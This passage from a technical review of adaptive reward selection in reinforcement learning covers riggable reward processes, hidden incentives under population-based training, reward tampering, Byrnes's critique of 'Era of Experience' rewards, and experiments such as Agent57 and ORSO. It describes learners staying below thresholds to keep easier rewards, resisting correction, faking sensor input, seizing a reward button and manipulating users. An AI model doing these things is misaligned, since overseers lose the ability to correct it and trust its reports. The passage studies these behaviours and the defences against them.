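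Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy π′ does so, compared with a policy π, if R(h) > R(h′) for every reward function R that the process could assign, every history h that π could produce and every history h′ that π′ could produce. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. Their Theorem 7 adds that

ρ is riggable ⇔ for some relabelling σ, the best policy for σ∘ρ sacrifices reward with certainty

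A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so an equal mixture of two rewards becomes an equal mixture of their replacements. For example, subtracting 1 from both career rewards whenever the child asks the mother is a relabelling. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with one set of rewards but produce clearly wasteful behaviour with another, even though its structure hasn't changed.

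### What the learners did in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce these behaviours by putting the career example in a grid of twelve squares. The father stands one square west of the learner and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly to the north, worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope directly to the south, worth 1 under the doctor reward. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

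Armstrong and colleagues compared two learners, both trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. The first parent the standard learner visits sets its reward, and if it visits neither, each reward function counts for half. The counterfactual learner is rewarded according to what the mother would have said, whether or not it visits her. The researchers judged both learners by the mother's answer, which they treated as correct.

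| What the parents say | Standard learner's best route | Score it counts for itself | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | To the mother, then the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Straight to the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | To the father, then where he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
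| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | To the father, then where he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard learner asks the mother a pointless question, since her answer is already certain. The banker reward counts in full only once the visit to her is in the history, so the learner walks five steps to collect money that was one step away.

In the second case, the learner visits neither parent. Visiting the father and then collecting the stethoscope would score 0.7. If the learner visits nobody, the banker reward keeps a probability of 0.5, so going to the money scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by the learner's own calculation. Under the mother's answer, the same move scores −0.1, which is the penalty for the step.

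In the third case, which is unriggable, the learner asks the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, this does not lower the score, which averages 5.2. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the learner collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. Its overall average is therefore 2.45.

The learner had only 36 states, so it could learn to avoid questions by trial and error, without anyone programming it to. But its training credited it with the full score of each episode, including whatever it gained by changing its own reward, and most selectors work differently.

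### Selectors are riggable by design

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss selectors, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. The robot hand's rule switches from the grasp reward to the lift reward once 90% of its grasps succeed, so a policy that reaches 95% will receive the lift reward next, and a policy that stays at 85% will keep the grasp reward. The expected reward depends on the policy, which makes the process riggable. Almost any selector that responds to performance is riggable too, because it gives different policies different rewards. The exceptions are coincidences like the chess case, where the effects cancel on average. A hand-planned schedule is uninfluenceable because it assigns the same rewards whatever the learner does.

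The definition fits some adaptive systems better than others. In ORSO, each policy keeps the same reward throughout training, so its behaviour can affect how much more training it gets but not which reward it trains on. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the language model affects its next reward, because the selector picks reward models according to how easily the language model learned from them. In Gu and colleagues' system, the model influences its practice problems but not its reward.

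Armstrong and colleagues' formal model also differs from real training in how behavior is scored. In the model, the process settles on one reward function at the end, and that function scores the whole history, including what the learner did before it knew the reward. In stage-by-stage training, each stage has its own reward signal, and a later switch doesn't change the scores of earlier stages.

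One could describe such training as using a single fixed reward function that adds up the stage scores, whatever signals produced them. The process would then be uninfluenceable, because it would assign the same function to every history, but the learner's situation would be the same. Armstrong and colleagues note a similar limit in their own theory, where the combined reward that a learner maximises doesn't determine whether the process behind it is riggable. So the label "uninfluenceable" depends partly on what the designers regard as the reward and what they regard as the world, and one can't tell from the label alone whether a learner would gain by steering.

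For example, suppose the robot hand's grasp reward is 10 times its success rate in each stage, while the harder lift reward is only 1 per stage. A hand that reaches 95% in the first of ten stages receives 9.5, then moves to the lift reward and receives 1 in each remaining stage, for a total of 18.5. A hand that stays at 85% receives 8.5 in every stage, for a total of 85. Within any one stage, 95% gives a higher reward than 85%, so a learner that maximises its reward stage by stage will keep improving. Only a learner that maximises the total over all ten stages would do better by staying below the threshold. The gap narrows if the lift reward soon matches the grasp reward. Engineers can therefore weaken the incentive by scaling the candidate rewards so that progress never causes a lasting drop in reward.

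Potential-based shaping has the same weakness when the learner maximises reward over more than one episode. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return of every route, and a selector that switches potentials between episodes can change that deduction. Suppose the starting potential is 12 after a success and 2 after a failure. In the three-state chain, a learner that always goes straight to the goal gets 9 − 12 = −3 per episode. If the chain also has a dead end with no reward, a learner that always ends there gets 0 − 2 = −2 per episode, so a learner that maximises its total over many episodes would choose the dead end. Giving the starting state the same potential in every candidate potential function removes the problem.

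### When a learner acts on the incentive

Most training algorithms work within a single stage or episode, which suggests that learners will usually miss these opportunities. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how reliable this protection is. It defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the ten-stage example, the robot hand's incentive to stay below 90% is present but hidden from a learner that looks only at the current stage.

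They built two very simple tests that a learner passes by ignoring an opportunity to change its own future inputs. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but can reduce later error by more.

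The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round's reward counts and the learner should always defect. Defecting passes the test because it shows that the long-term incentive has stayed hidden.

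Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. An outer loop regularly compares their scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often failed the tests, and more often when comparisons were frequent, even though the reward, loss and inner training algorithm were unchanged.

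This happens partly because the outer loop measures results over a longer period than the learners do. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to raise their reward summed over a set period, cooperation appeared only if that period was longer than one step. But population-based training revealed the incentive even when it compared the learners after every step. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to have a high score when the learners are compared, and the outer loop copies it.

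The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, it mostly recorded cooperation following cooperation and defection following defection, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting. Restricting a learner to short-term reward is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

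A selector is also an outer loop, though usually a less powerful one. Population-based training copies networks, so it can directly favour whatever behaviour scored well. A selector that only picks rewards for one shared policy influences behaviour indirectly. Krueger and colleagues didn't test a selector, but their explanation suggests that the risk should be greatest if the selector compares results over many stages and the policy's behaviour in one stage can raise the selection criterion in another. In principle, a model that knew enough about its own training could also act to shape it, even if no outer loop had favoured such behaviour.

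Krueger and colleagues' third experiment simulated a news service. Recommending an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users visited more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender was a small network trained to predict which article a user would click. It could do better by predicting more accurately or by making its users more predictable. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the user base and the users' interests faster, and it changed their interests more overall. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Weaker recommenders caused less change with population-based training than without it. Krueger and colleagues built the users' changeability into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how strong such effects are in real services. But it suggests that tests on weak learners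 may miss an incentive that stronger learners will find.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so whatever a learner invests in one copy benefits the next learner to arrive there. In the two simple tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations with frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

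### Remedies and their costs

Armstrong and colleagues' own remedy is counterfactual learning, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with a reward written on paper in an envelope. If the learner must maximise the reward that was written there an hour ago, it can't influence the reward. If it must maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. Under counterfactual learning, it must maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the learner on. It can still write on the paper, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been written there.

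In general, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and give each environment the reward functions that the original process would have assigned if the learner had followed π₀ there:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

In the grid, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. If the designers had chosen a default policy of walking west, the father's answer would have been the correct one.

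This remedy would remove most of the benefit of a selector. A counterfactual selector would pick each signal based on the record that the default policy would have produced. The real learner couldn't steer the choice, but the selector also couldn't adapt to the learner's progress, so the result would be close to a hand-planned schedule. Armstrong and colleagues accept a cost of this kind. They write that a process which humans can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so an uninfluenceable one requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. They leave open whether a compromise process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

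In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) look for ways to keep the reward changeable while removing the learner's reason to interfere with it. In their example, a learner on another grid pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the initial reward mistakenly favours rocks. If the learner passes the user, the user corrects the reward. The learner can also step on two special squares that change what rocks and diamonds are worth. A standard learner uses the squares to make both objects valuable and collects everything.

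Everitt and colleagues' first alternative changes what the learner maximises. At time k, a standard learner plans to maximise Σ R(s_t; θ_t), where θ_t is the reward function in force at each later time t. The alternative learner plans to maximise Σ R(s_t; θ_k), so it evaluates all future states with the reward function in force at time k. It therefore gains nothing by changing the reward function to give higher rewards later. How it responds to corrections depends on how it plans.

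| Design | What the best policy does in the grid | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the current reward and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Uses the current reward and ignores later changes to it | Takes no steps to avoid or cause a correction, and collects diamonds | Doesn't prepare for corrections |
| Treats the intended reward as an unknown fact (direct learning) | Visits the user early, if it knows the user is reliable | Designers must specify how the user's feedback relates to the intended reward |
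| Uses the reward that a safe default policy would have led to | Works out that this reward favours diamonds, and collects them | May ignore a real correction |

A learner that plans for later changes to its reward expects its future self to pursue whatever reward is then in force, so it can keep that future self working for the current reward only by preventing the change. A learner that ignores later changes plans as if the current reward will last forever, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a correction. Stage-by-stage training resembles this second design, because the policy trains on the current reward and its objective doesn't refer to the next one. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the choice of algorithm may determine which design results. Some versions of the SARSA algorithm may plan for changes, and Q-learning may ignore them.

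These results assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly, that it scores only the state of the world, and, for the learner that plans for later changes, that it carries no information about what will happen next. The first assumption could fail, as Everitt and colleagues point out, if others can see the reward function, because a learner might then change it to convince them that the learner will cooperate. The second is a real concern for a selector that uses a shared policy, because feeding the policy its current signal, or including the selector's choices in the score, breaks the separation on which the result depends.

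Direct learning lets the learner plan for corrections without resisting them. Because it treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed fact, it has a reason to make the feedback more informative and no reason to bias it. That incentive can still cause trouble, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of a learner that forcefully interrogates its user. The learner also can't check its assumptions about feedback against experience, since it never observes the intended reward. If those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as noise. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining designs. The learner could use an uninfluenceable process while it works well, but plan as if the user will never replace that process, so that it has no reason to prevent the replacement.

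None of these designs protects the information that goes into the reward. In another grid, the learner can tape pictures of diamonds over part of its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real. A selector is vulnerable in the same way wherever a learner's behaviour can distort an evaluation. Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. The reward function could take the whole history of actions and observations as input, which could in principle allow it to detect the tampering, though they call this "perhaps impractical". It could instead score the learner's internal estimate of the state of the world, but this works only if people can build a reward function that reads those estimates correctly.

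### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton (2025) propose adaptive rewards on a much larger scale in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems trained on human data and judgments can't go far beyond what humans already know. Future systems, they say, should learn from months or years of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable events such as exam results, heart rates or carbon dioxide levels. Silver is now a cofounder of Ineffable Intelligence, a startup valued at $5 billion that plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

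No single measurement can capture everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton propose adapting the reward "in a user-guided manner". A neural network would combine measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The learner would maximise the current reward. The user would report how satisfied they are, and an outer process would use this feedback to adjust the network so that satisfaction rises. In this scheme, the measurements are the candidate signals, the network is the selector and user satisfaction is the selection criterion.

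The scheme is almost certainly riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' standard, because the user modifies the reward while the learner is running and the learner's behaviour affects the user. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that a very capable learner would exploit the scheme at both levels. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the learner could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on signs of human happiness or distress, it could force or manipulate people into giving the right signs.

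Byrnes then considers whether the outer process helps, imagining that it sets the weights of 100 different measurements. If every combination leads a powerful learner to behave dangerously, choosing among them better doesn't make the learner safe. Byrnes calls this space of rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The objection has the same form as the earlier point that a selector can't do better than its best candidate, but the stakes are far higher.

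Silver and Sutton's best reply is that no single reward has to be safe forever. They argue that people can correct a misaligned reward step by step, much as they revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits a loophole. If a system told to make paperclips began to cause concern, the reward could change before the system consumed the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Their reply answers part of the objection, because Byrnes's premise is about a powerful learner that pursues one bad reward without limit. A series of flawed rewards could still turn out well if people dropped each one in time.

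The reply assumes that people notice the problem in time and that the learner doesn't interfere with the correction. Byrnes accepts that engineers can fix today's systems this way, by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once a system can plan well enough to avoid correction, for example by hiding its intentions. Everitt and colleagues' analysis suggests that this isn't inevitable, since a learner can make long-term plans under its current reward and still have no reason to prevent a change. But Silver and Sutton don't specify such a design. They want the learner to predict the consequences of its actions, including its future conversations with the user. In a footnote, they also suggest viewing human feedback as the learner's one overall objective, which would give it a direct incentive to obtain good feedback by any available means.

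A commenter on Byrnes's post argues instead that commercial pressure will force developers to solve the problem. If systems write papers that look good but are wrong, or code that earns reward but doesn't work, the flaws will hold back their capabilities too, and developers will have to learn to specify rewards properly. Byrnes replies that a much cruder fix would be enough to make a profit. A person could hold a reward button and press it only after confirming that the work succeeded, for instance by checking that the money had reached the bank. This would work until the system could seize the button. It would also fail for work such as alignment research, where wrong arguments can convince people, so the system would learn to produce whatever convinces them.

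In the same discussion, Byrnes says he expects a learner to want the noticeable events that usually came just before a reward, and not necessarily the reward signal itself. A learner trained with a reward button would probably want someone to press it, but might have no interest in cutting open the wall to reach the wire behind it, even if it understood the wiring. Humans who know how addictive drugs work often avoid them for a similar reason. So a learner won't necessarily tamper with its reward just because tampering would increase it. Byrnes doesn't find this comforting, because a learner that wants the button pressed still has a reason to take control of the button.

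## Experiments in simulated robots and games: choosing among reward functions

The theory doesn't establish how much a selector helps in practice. Measuring this requires comparing the selector with a good fixed reward function and with random choice from the same candidates. The random comparison is needed because variety alone may help a learner.

### Auxiliary rewards for a robot arm

In 2018, Riedmiller and colleagues made both comparisons with Scheduled Auxiliary Control, their system in which a scheduler switches a robot arm between policies for the task reward and policies for simple auxiliary rewards such as touch. A random scheduler gives every policy the same chance. A learned scheduler looks at how much task reward followed each choice in the last 50 trials and picks a policy with a probability proportional to

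exp(average task reward / η)

The temperature η controls how strongly the scheduler favours the best policy so far. With η = 1, the scheduler is about seven times as likely to pick a choice that led to an average task reward of 2 as one that led to an average of 0.

There were also two controls. One learned from all the same rewards, but its task-reward policy always controlled the arm. The other learned only from the task reward, using a standard algorithm called DDPG.

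In the first test, a simulated arm had to stack a block on a slightly larger one. The task reward was 1 while the small block rested on the other without touching the robot or the ground, and 0 otherwise. Over five runs of each method, DDPG never learned the task, and the control that always followed the task-reward policy learned it late and unreliably. With the random scheduler, the system learned the task in every run, after about 5,000 trials on each of 36 simulated arms. With the learned scheduler, it learned faster and reached slightly better final performance. So most of the gain over a fixed choice came from acting on the auxiliary rewards at all, rather than from choosing well among them.

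Choosing well mattered more on harder tasks. When the arm had to stack a banana-shaped object on a block, both schedulers succeeded, but the learned one had a clearer lead. In the hardest task, the arm had to open a box and put two blocks inside, with 15 auxiliary rewards and 4 task rewards. Only the learned scheduler managed it, while the random one got a single block into the box. Each simulated trial allowed two choices, so a random scheduler with 19 policies would choose any given ordered pair about once in 361 trials. That may be too rare for a task whose steps must be done in order.

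The learned scheduler also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to lift a block in about 10 hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 test trials.

### Exploration and novelty in Atari games

*Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) used a bandit to choose how a game-playing agent behaves while it gathers experience. The reward stays the same, and the bandit chooses among settings such as how often the agent acts at random, how often it repeats its last action and how optimistic it is about uncertain outcomes.

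Ideally, the selection criterion would be learning progress, or how much the policy improves after training on the experience a setting produces. Measuring this takes a lot of computation, so Schaul and colleagues used the episode's game score instead. In a small grid world where they could calculate the true learning progress, a bandit that used it came close to the best fixed setting, while one that used a substitute requiring less computation did worse.

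Their selector chooses each setting with a probability proportional to

(½ + number of above-average episodes) / (1 + number of episodes)

The selector counts only episodes in a recent window. A setting with 7 above-average episodes out of 9 gets 0.75, and one with 1 out of 9 gets 0.15. A setting with no episodes in the window gets 0.5, so one that did badly early gets another chance once its failures leave the window. The selector also shortens the window when recent results alone would have predicted the latest score better than the full window did.

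No fixed setting was best on all 15 Atari games. Committing to the setting that was ahead after the first 10% of training often made final performance much worse. Two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, sometimes did much worse than random choice because they settled too early on settings that helped only at first. UCB1 had the same weakness in the robot-hand example.

Choosing settings at random worked well when the researchers had already removed the bad ones from the list, but much less well on longer lists that included them. The new bandit recovered most of that loss, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers added settings that biased the agent towards particular actions, which brought the number of combinations to more than 7.5 million.

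On the full set of 57 games, the bandit's median score was 113% on a scale where random play is 0 and a human benchmark is 100%. A well-tuned fixed setting, already common in the literature, scored 118%. Given error margins of 2 and 6 points, the bandit roughly matched that setting without needing the tuning.

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, extended this idea to the reward itself. Their agent trains on

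game reward + β × novelty reward

where the novelty reward is high in situations that the agent has rarely met, either in the current episode or in training as a whole. The candidates are 32 pairs of a novelty weight β and a discount factor γ. High novelty weights go with lower discount factors, which make the agent look less far ahead. All 32 policies share the same networks, which receive the number of the current pair as an input.

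An earlier agent, Never Give Up (NGU), picked a pair at random for each episode. Agent57 uses an upper-confidence-bound rule based on only the last 160 episodes, and it still picks at random half the time. The rule uses the game score without the novelty reward, so a policy can't gain an advantage in selection just by visiting new places.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. The table shows how much adaptive choice may have contributed. The capped mean counts every score above the benchmark as 100%, so very high scores on some games can't offset failures on others. R2D2 is an older agent without a novelty reward.

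| Agent | What it chooses adaptively | Capped mean | Games above the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, with the same training loss as Agent57 | Nothing | 94.2% | 52 |
| The same agent with a selector | Discount factor | 96.9% | 54 |
| NGU | Nothing (random choice of pair) | 95.1% | 51 |
| Agent57 | Novelty weight and discount factor | 100% | 57 |

Agent57 differs from NGU in other ways too, including separate networks for the game reward and the novelty reward. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore tested the selector separately on ten especially hard games. Adding it to R2D2 raised the capped mean score by nearly 20 percentage points. But ordinary R2D2 has only one discount factor, so this gain reflects both having several and choosing well among them. Adding the selector to NGU with separate networks comes closer to isolating the benefit of choosing well, and that gain was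 smaller. In both tests, the selector also picked the policy for the final evaluation, which may account for some of the improvement.

Part of the benefit came from tuning the reward to each game. In *Skiing*, the agent gets its reward only at the end of a run, so it needs a discount factor very close to 1. R2D2 could beat the human benchmark there with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999, but that value made training very unstable across the full set of games. Agent57's selector soon settled on a high discount factor in *Skiing* and usually chose a high novelty weight in *Hero*.

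In other games, including *Gravitar* and *Crazy Climber*, the selector began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that gave more weight to distant rewards and less to novelty. A person might have planned a similar schedule. Neither test compared the selector with the best fixed pair for each game, so they don't show how much changing the pair over time helped.

### Finding the best of many written rewards

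Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a ball on a table, running with a four-legged "ant", running with a humanoid, and turning an object with each of two kinds of robot hand. They varied the number of candidate rewards from GPT-4 (4, 8 or 16) and the training budget (5, 10 or 15 times the length of a normal training run). They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs per task.

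The main baseline was equal training, which fully trains a policy on each candidate reward function and keeps the best. At the largest budget, ORSO's task reward was 56% higher on average than equal training's. Equal training uses most of its budget on reward functions that turn out to be bad, and when a set has 16 candidates, even the largest budget is too small to train fully on all of them.

Some of the 56% gain could come from extra rounds of rewriting the reward functions, rather than from better selection among them. ORSO prompts GPT-4 for new candidates once any policy has had a full training run, so a selector that concentrates training on one good reward function gets its next set sooner.

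ORSO's policies were on average as good as those trained on rewards written by human experts, and at the two larger budgets they were better. The training algorithm's settings came from work with the expert rewards, which if anything favoured the experts. But ORSO used 5 to 15 normal training runs per search, while a policy with an expert reward needed one. The comparison also doesn't count any trial and error the experts needed to write their rewards.

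Equal training can make up some of the difference by training many policies in parallel. Zhang and colleagues estimated that equal training would need up to eight graphics processors to match expert-level performance as quickly as ORSO does on one. They based the estimate on the time a single training iteration takes and did not time whole searches.

D3RB did best on average among the selectors, and Exp3 was a close second. UCB, explore-then-commit (which tries every candidate a few times and then keeps the best one) and epsilon-greedy (which usually picks the best candidate so far and occasionally a random one) did worse. Even the simple methods clearly beat training all candidates equally, so with up to 16 candidates, dropping bad reward functions early mattered more than the exact selection rule.

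The choice of selector mattered more with long lists of candidate rewards. Zhang and colleagues gave the selectors 48 or 96 candidates for the ant task and did not let GPT-4 replace any of them, so rewriting could not improve the results. Shared equally among 96 candidates, the budget of 15 normal runs would give each about 16% of a run. D3RB consistently found a good reward. UCB, explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy did not beat the expert reward on average, and their results depended more on luck in training. Exp3 and uniform choice used too much of the budget on exploration.

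To check these choices, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on all 96 rewards separately, with five runs each. The best reward had an average score of 10.24, while more than two dozen scored below 5. D3RB's choices included the best reward, the fifth best (9.77) and the eighth best (9.55).

The separate runs produced no reward far better than the ones D3RB chose, so crossing learning curves did not lead it to neglect an excellent reward that starts slowly here. But the ant's task reward measures progress at every step. Long flat starts are more likely with the robot hands, whose task reward is sparse, and the 96-candidate test didn't include the hands.

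ORSO trains a separate policy for each reward function, so these experiments show that a selector can find a good fixed reward with little compute. They don't test whether a single policy learns better when its reward changes during training.

The humanoid task shows a weakness in ORSO's reliance on a task reward, which in this case measures only progress towards a target. The reward that ORSO selected has a single term, exp(speed towards the target / 0.1) − 1, which nearly triples when the speed increases from 1.0 to 1.1. The expert reward also includes terms for upright posture and effort. ORSO's chosen reward and the task reward include neither, so a lurching run would count as much as a smooth one that covered the same distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model or a model of human preferences could replace the handwritten task reward. The selector would then favour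 rewards that exploit that model's mistakes.

### Changing the reward for one continuing learner

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) changes the reward of a single policy while it trains. The designer describes the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express requirements such as "touch the red ball, then the green one". A program translates the description into a set of stages and gives each stage a distance from completion. The learner's reward for each step is the amount by which the step reduces this distance. When the learner succeeds too rarely, a simple rule changes the distances, and therefore the rewards, without choosing from a list of candidates.

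In one example, a robot on a grid has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 after the first flag and 0 after the second, so each flag earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that reaches one flag quickly and then runs out of time earns the highest return.

| Route | Return at first | Return after one update |
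|---|---|---|
| One flag at step 10, then out of time | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| First flag at step 16, second at step 20 | 0.34 | 13.85 |
| Straight to the yellow flag | 0 | 0 |

After a set number of episodes, the rule compares the success rate with a threshold. If the rate is below the threshold, the rule adds a constant to the distances of the best stage the current policy reaches and every stage further from completion. With a constant of 100, the distance becomes 102 at the start and 101 after one flag, while completion stays at 0. Reaching the first flag still earns 1, but reaching the second now earns 101, so completing the task becomes the best route.

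Kwon and colleagues prove that, after enough updates, at least one policy with the highest expected return also gets as far through the task as any policy can. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find that policy.

The rule is also riggable, because failing now makes later success more valuable. But the algorithms in these experiments maximise reward within an episode, so the incentive to fail should not normally show in their behaviour.

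The experiments covered two grid worlds, a game of touching coloured balls in order and a simulated running robot. Each had a normal version, a noisy version and one in which part of the task was impossible. Across 10 runs of each method, the adaptive rewards generally led to faster learning and better final policies than several established methods that use the same kind of task description.

The difference was clearest when part of the task was impossible, for example because the office the agent had to reach was blocked. The established methods, which use potential-based shaping, learned little in these versions. To be safe, potential-based shaping must give every end state a potential of zero. Kwon and colleagues explain that good and bad endings therefore have the same potential, so ending an episode after completing part of the task looks no better than ending it in a collision.

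The adaptive method did worse than two other methods in the noisy version of an office task. Kwon and colleagues think the agent got stuck fetching coffee from the nearer machine, which made the rest of its route longer. When the same policy is trained throughout, an early habit like this can persist after the reward changes. Longer intervals between updates worked better in tasks the agent could complete, because it had more time to adjust, but they slowed learning when part of the task was impossible.

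These results don't isolate the effect of changing the reward during training. In the flag example, setting the second flag's reward to 101 from the start would also have made the complete route best. The baselines didn't include a policy trained from the start on the final version of the reward. The experiments therefore show that the rule can find useful reward sizes automatically, but not that changing the sizes during training works better than starting with the final ones.

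### Searching for better candidates

Some recent work tries to improve the list of candidates itself. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, have a language model write reward code and organise its attempts as a tree, in which each new reward branches off from an earlier one. The system trains a policy on each reward for a fixed number of steps and records the task score and other details of the training run. It then picks a promising branch with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances good results against branches it has rarely tried. At each fork, it takes the reward with the highest value of

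(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ × [√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N) + v]

Q reflects the task scores of a reward and of the rewards derived from it, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The square root term is an exploration bonus like the one in UCB1. The last term, v, comes from the language model's forecast of whether training on this reward would produce an expert-level policy. Gao and colleagues added it because early rewards for hard tasks often score close to zero, which gives the search little basis for choosing among them. The weight λ shrinks over time, so actual results gradually replace the forecasts.

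The language model can then change the structure or weights of the chosen reward, combine it with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree, review the steps that led to it, or write a deliberately different one. Earlier systems such as Eureka, which keeps only the best reward from each batch, and Revolve, which keeps a changing population of rewards, use less of this history. RF-Agent outperformed similar existing methods across 17 simulated tasks, including walking and two-handed manipulation.

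Unlike ORSO, RF-Agent gives each reward function a complete training run, so it saves time only by writing better reward functions. Neither system trains a single policy on a sequence of reward functions.

### Training on many rewards at once

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a learner on several reward functions instead of choosing one. The learner always acts according to the task reward, but it also learns from other rewards it could have received for the same actions. This is possible because many control rewards combine separate measurements, such as speed and energy use, which the system can store and recombine with different weights.

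Suppose a robot moves at speed 2 and uses 3 units of energy. If the task reward is speed minus 0.1 times energy, this step earns 1.7. If the energy penalty were four times as large, the same step would earn 0.8. The learner can train on both rewards without taking another step, as long as the network receives an input that identifies the reward function. In the standard version, about half the updates use the task reward, and the rest use randomly chosen alternatives in which each weight is between a quarter and four times its original value.

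Nauman and colleagues added this to a strong existing algorithm and tested it on 23 control tasks, with 10 runs each. Performance on the original task reward rose by about 10%. In another experiment, learners trained on several tasks at once and used the other tasks' rewards as alternatives. On a set of tasks with a simulated dog, they reached 80% performance after about 200,000 steps, 2.3 times as fast as without the extra rewards. Updates were only about 10% slower.

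In follow-up tests, performance fell when the network had no input indicating which reward applied, and the extra rewards didn't help a small network. The learner also did better on its main task when it always pursued the task reward than when it pursued randomly chosen ones.

This last result seems to conflict with Riedmiller and colleagues' experiment, where always acting on the task reward led to slow and unreliable learning. The results probably differ because Riedmiller and colleagues' arm almost never earned the task reward by chance, so it needed the auxiliary rewards to reach useful situations. The rewards in Nauman and colleagues' experiments usually give feedback throughout an episode, so acting on the task reward already produces useful experience. Extra rewards can help by changing what the learner does and by teaching it more from what it has done. Nauman and colleagues tested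 these effects separately on the dog tasks. Learning from more rewards and using experience gathered for the other tasks each helped, but combining them worked best.

Random choice among the extra rewards leaves room for improvement. On eight humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues removed one extra reward at a time and measured the change in learning. Including a reward helped by 2% on average, but the effect ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain, depending on the task. Rewards that were less similar to the task reward tended to help more (the correlation between similarity and benefit was −0.41), so a selector that favored similar rewards would tend to pick the less useful ones. Nauman and colleagues leave open how to choose the extra rewards.

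## Experiments with language models: choosing and weighting reward models

In simulated control, most selectors could measure their results against a task reward, but developers of language models often don't have one. They can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but for a story or medical advice they rely on reward models or lists of criteria, each of which captures only part of what people want. Many developers therefore use several and need a way to combine them. The experiments below all use fairly small open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

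### Three ways to use several reward models

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons not to depend on a single reward model, apart from the difference between judging stories and judging mathematics. Public leaderboards may rank reward models in the wrong order, because some of the human comparisons they use are wrong or ambiguous. A language model trained against one reward model for long enough can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

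Reward models also disagree a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues compared how four reward models from a leaderboard, each with about 7 billion parameters, ranked pairs of answers to exam questions. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, agreement was 0.77 between Qwen and Zephyr but 0.43 between Qwen and OLMo.

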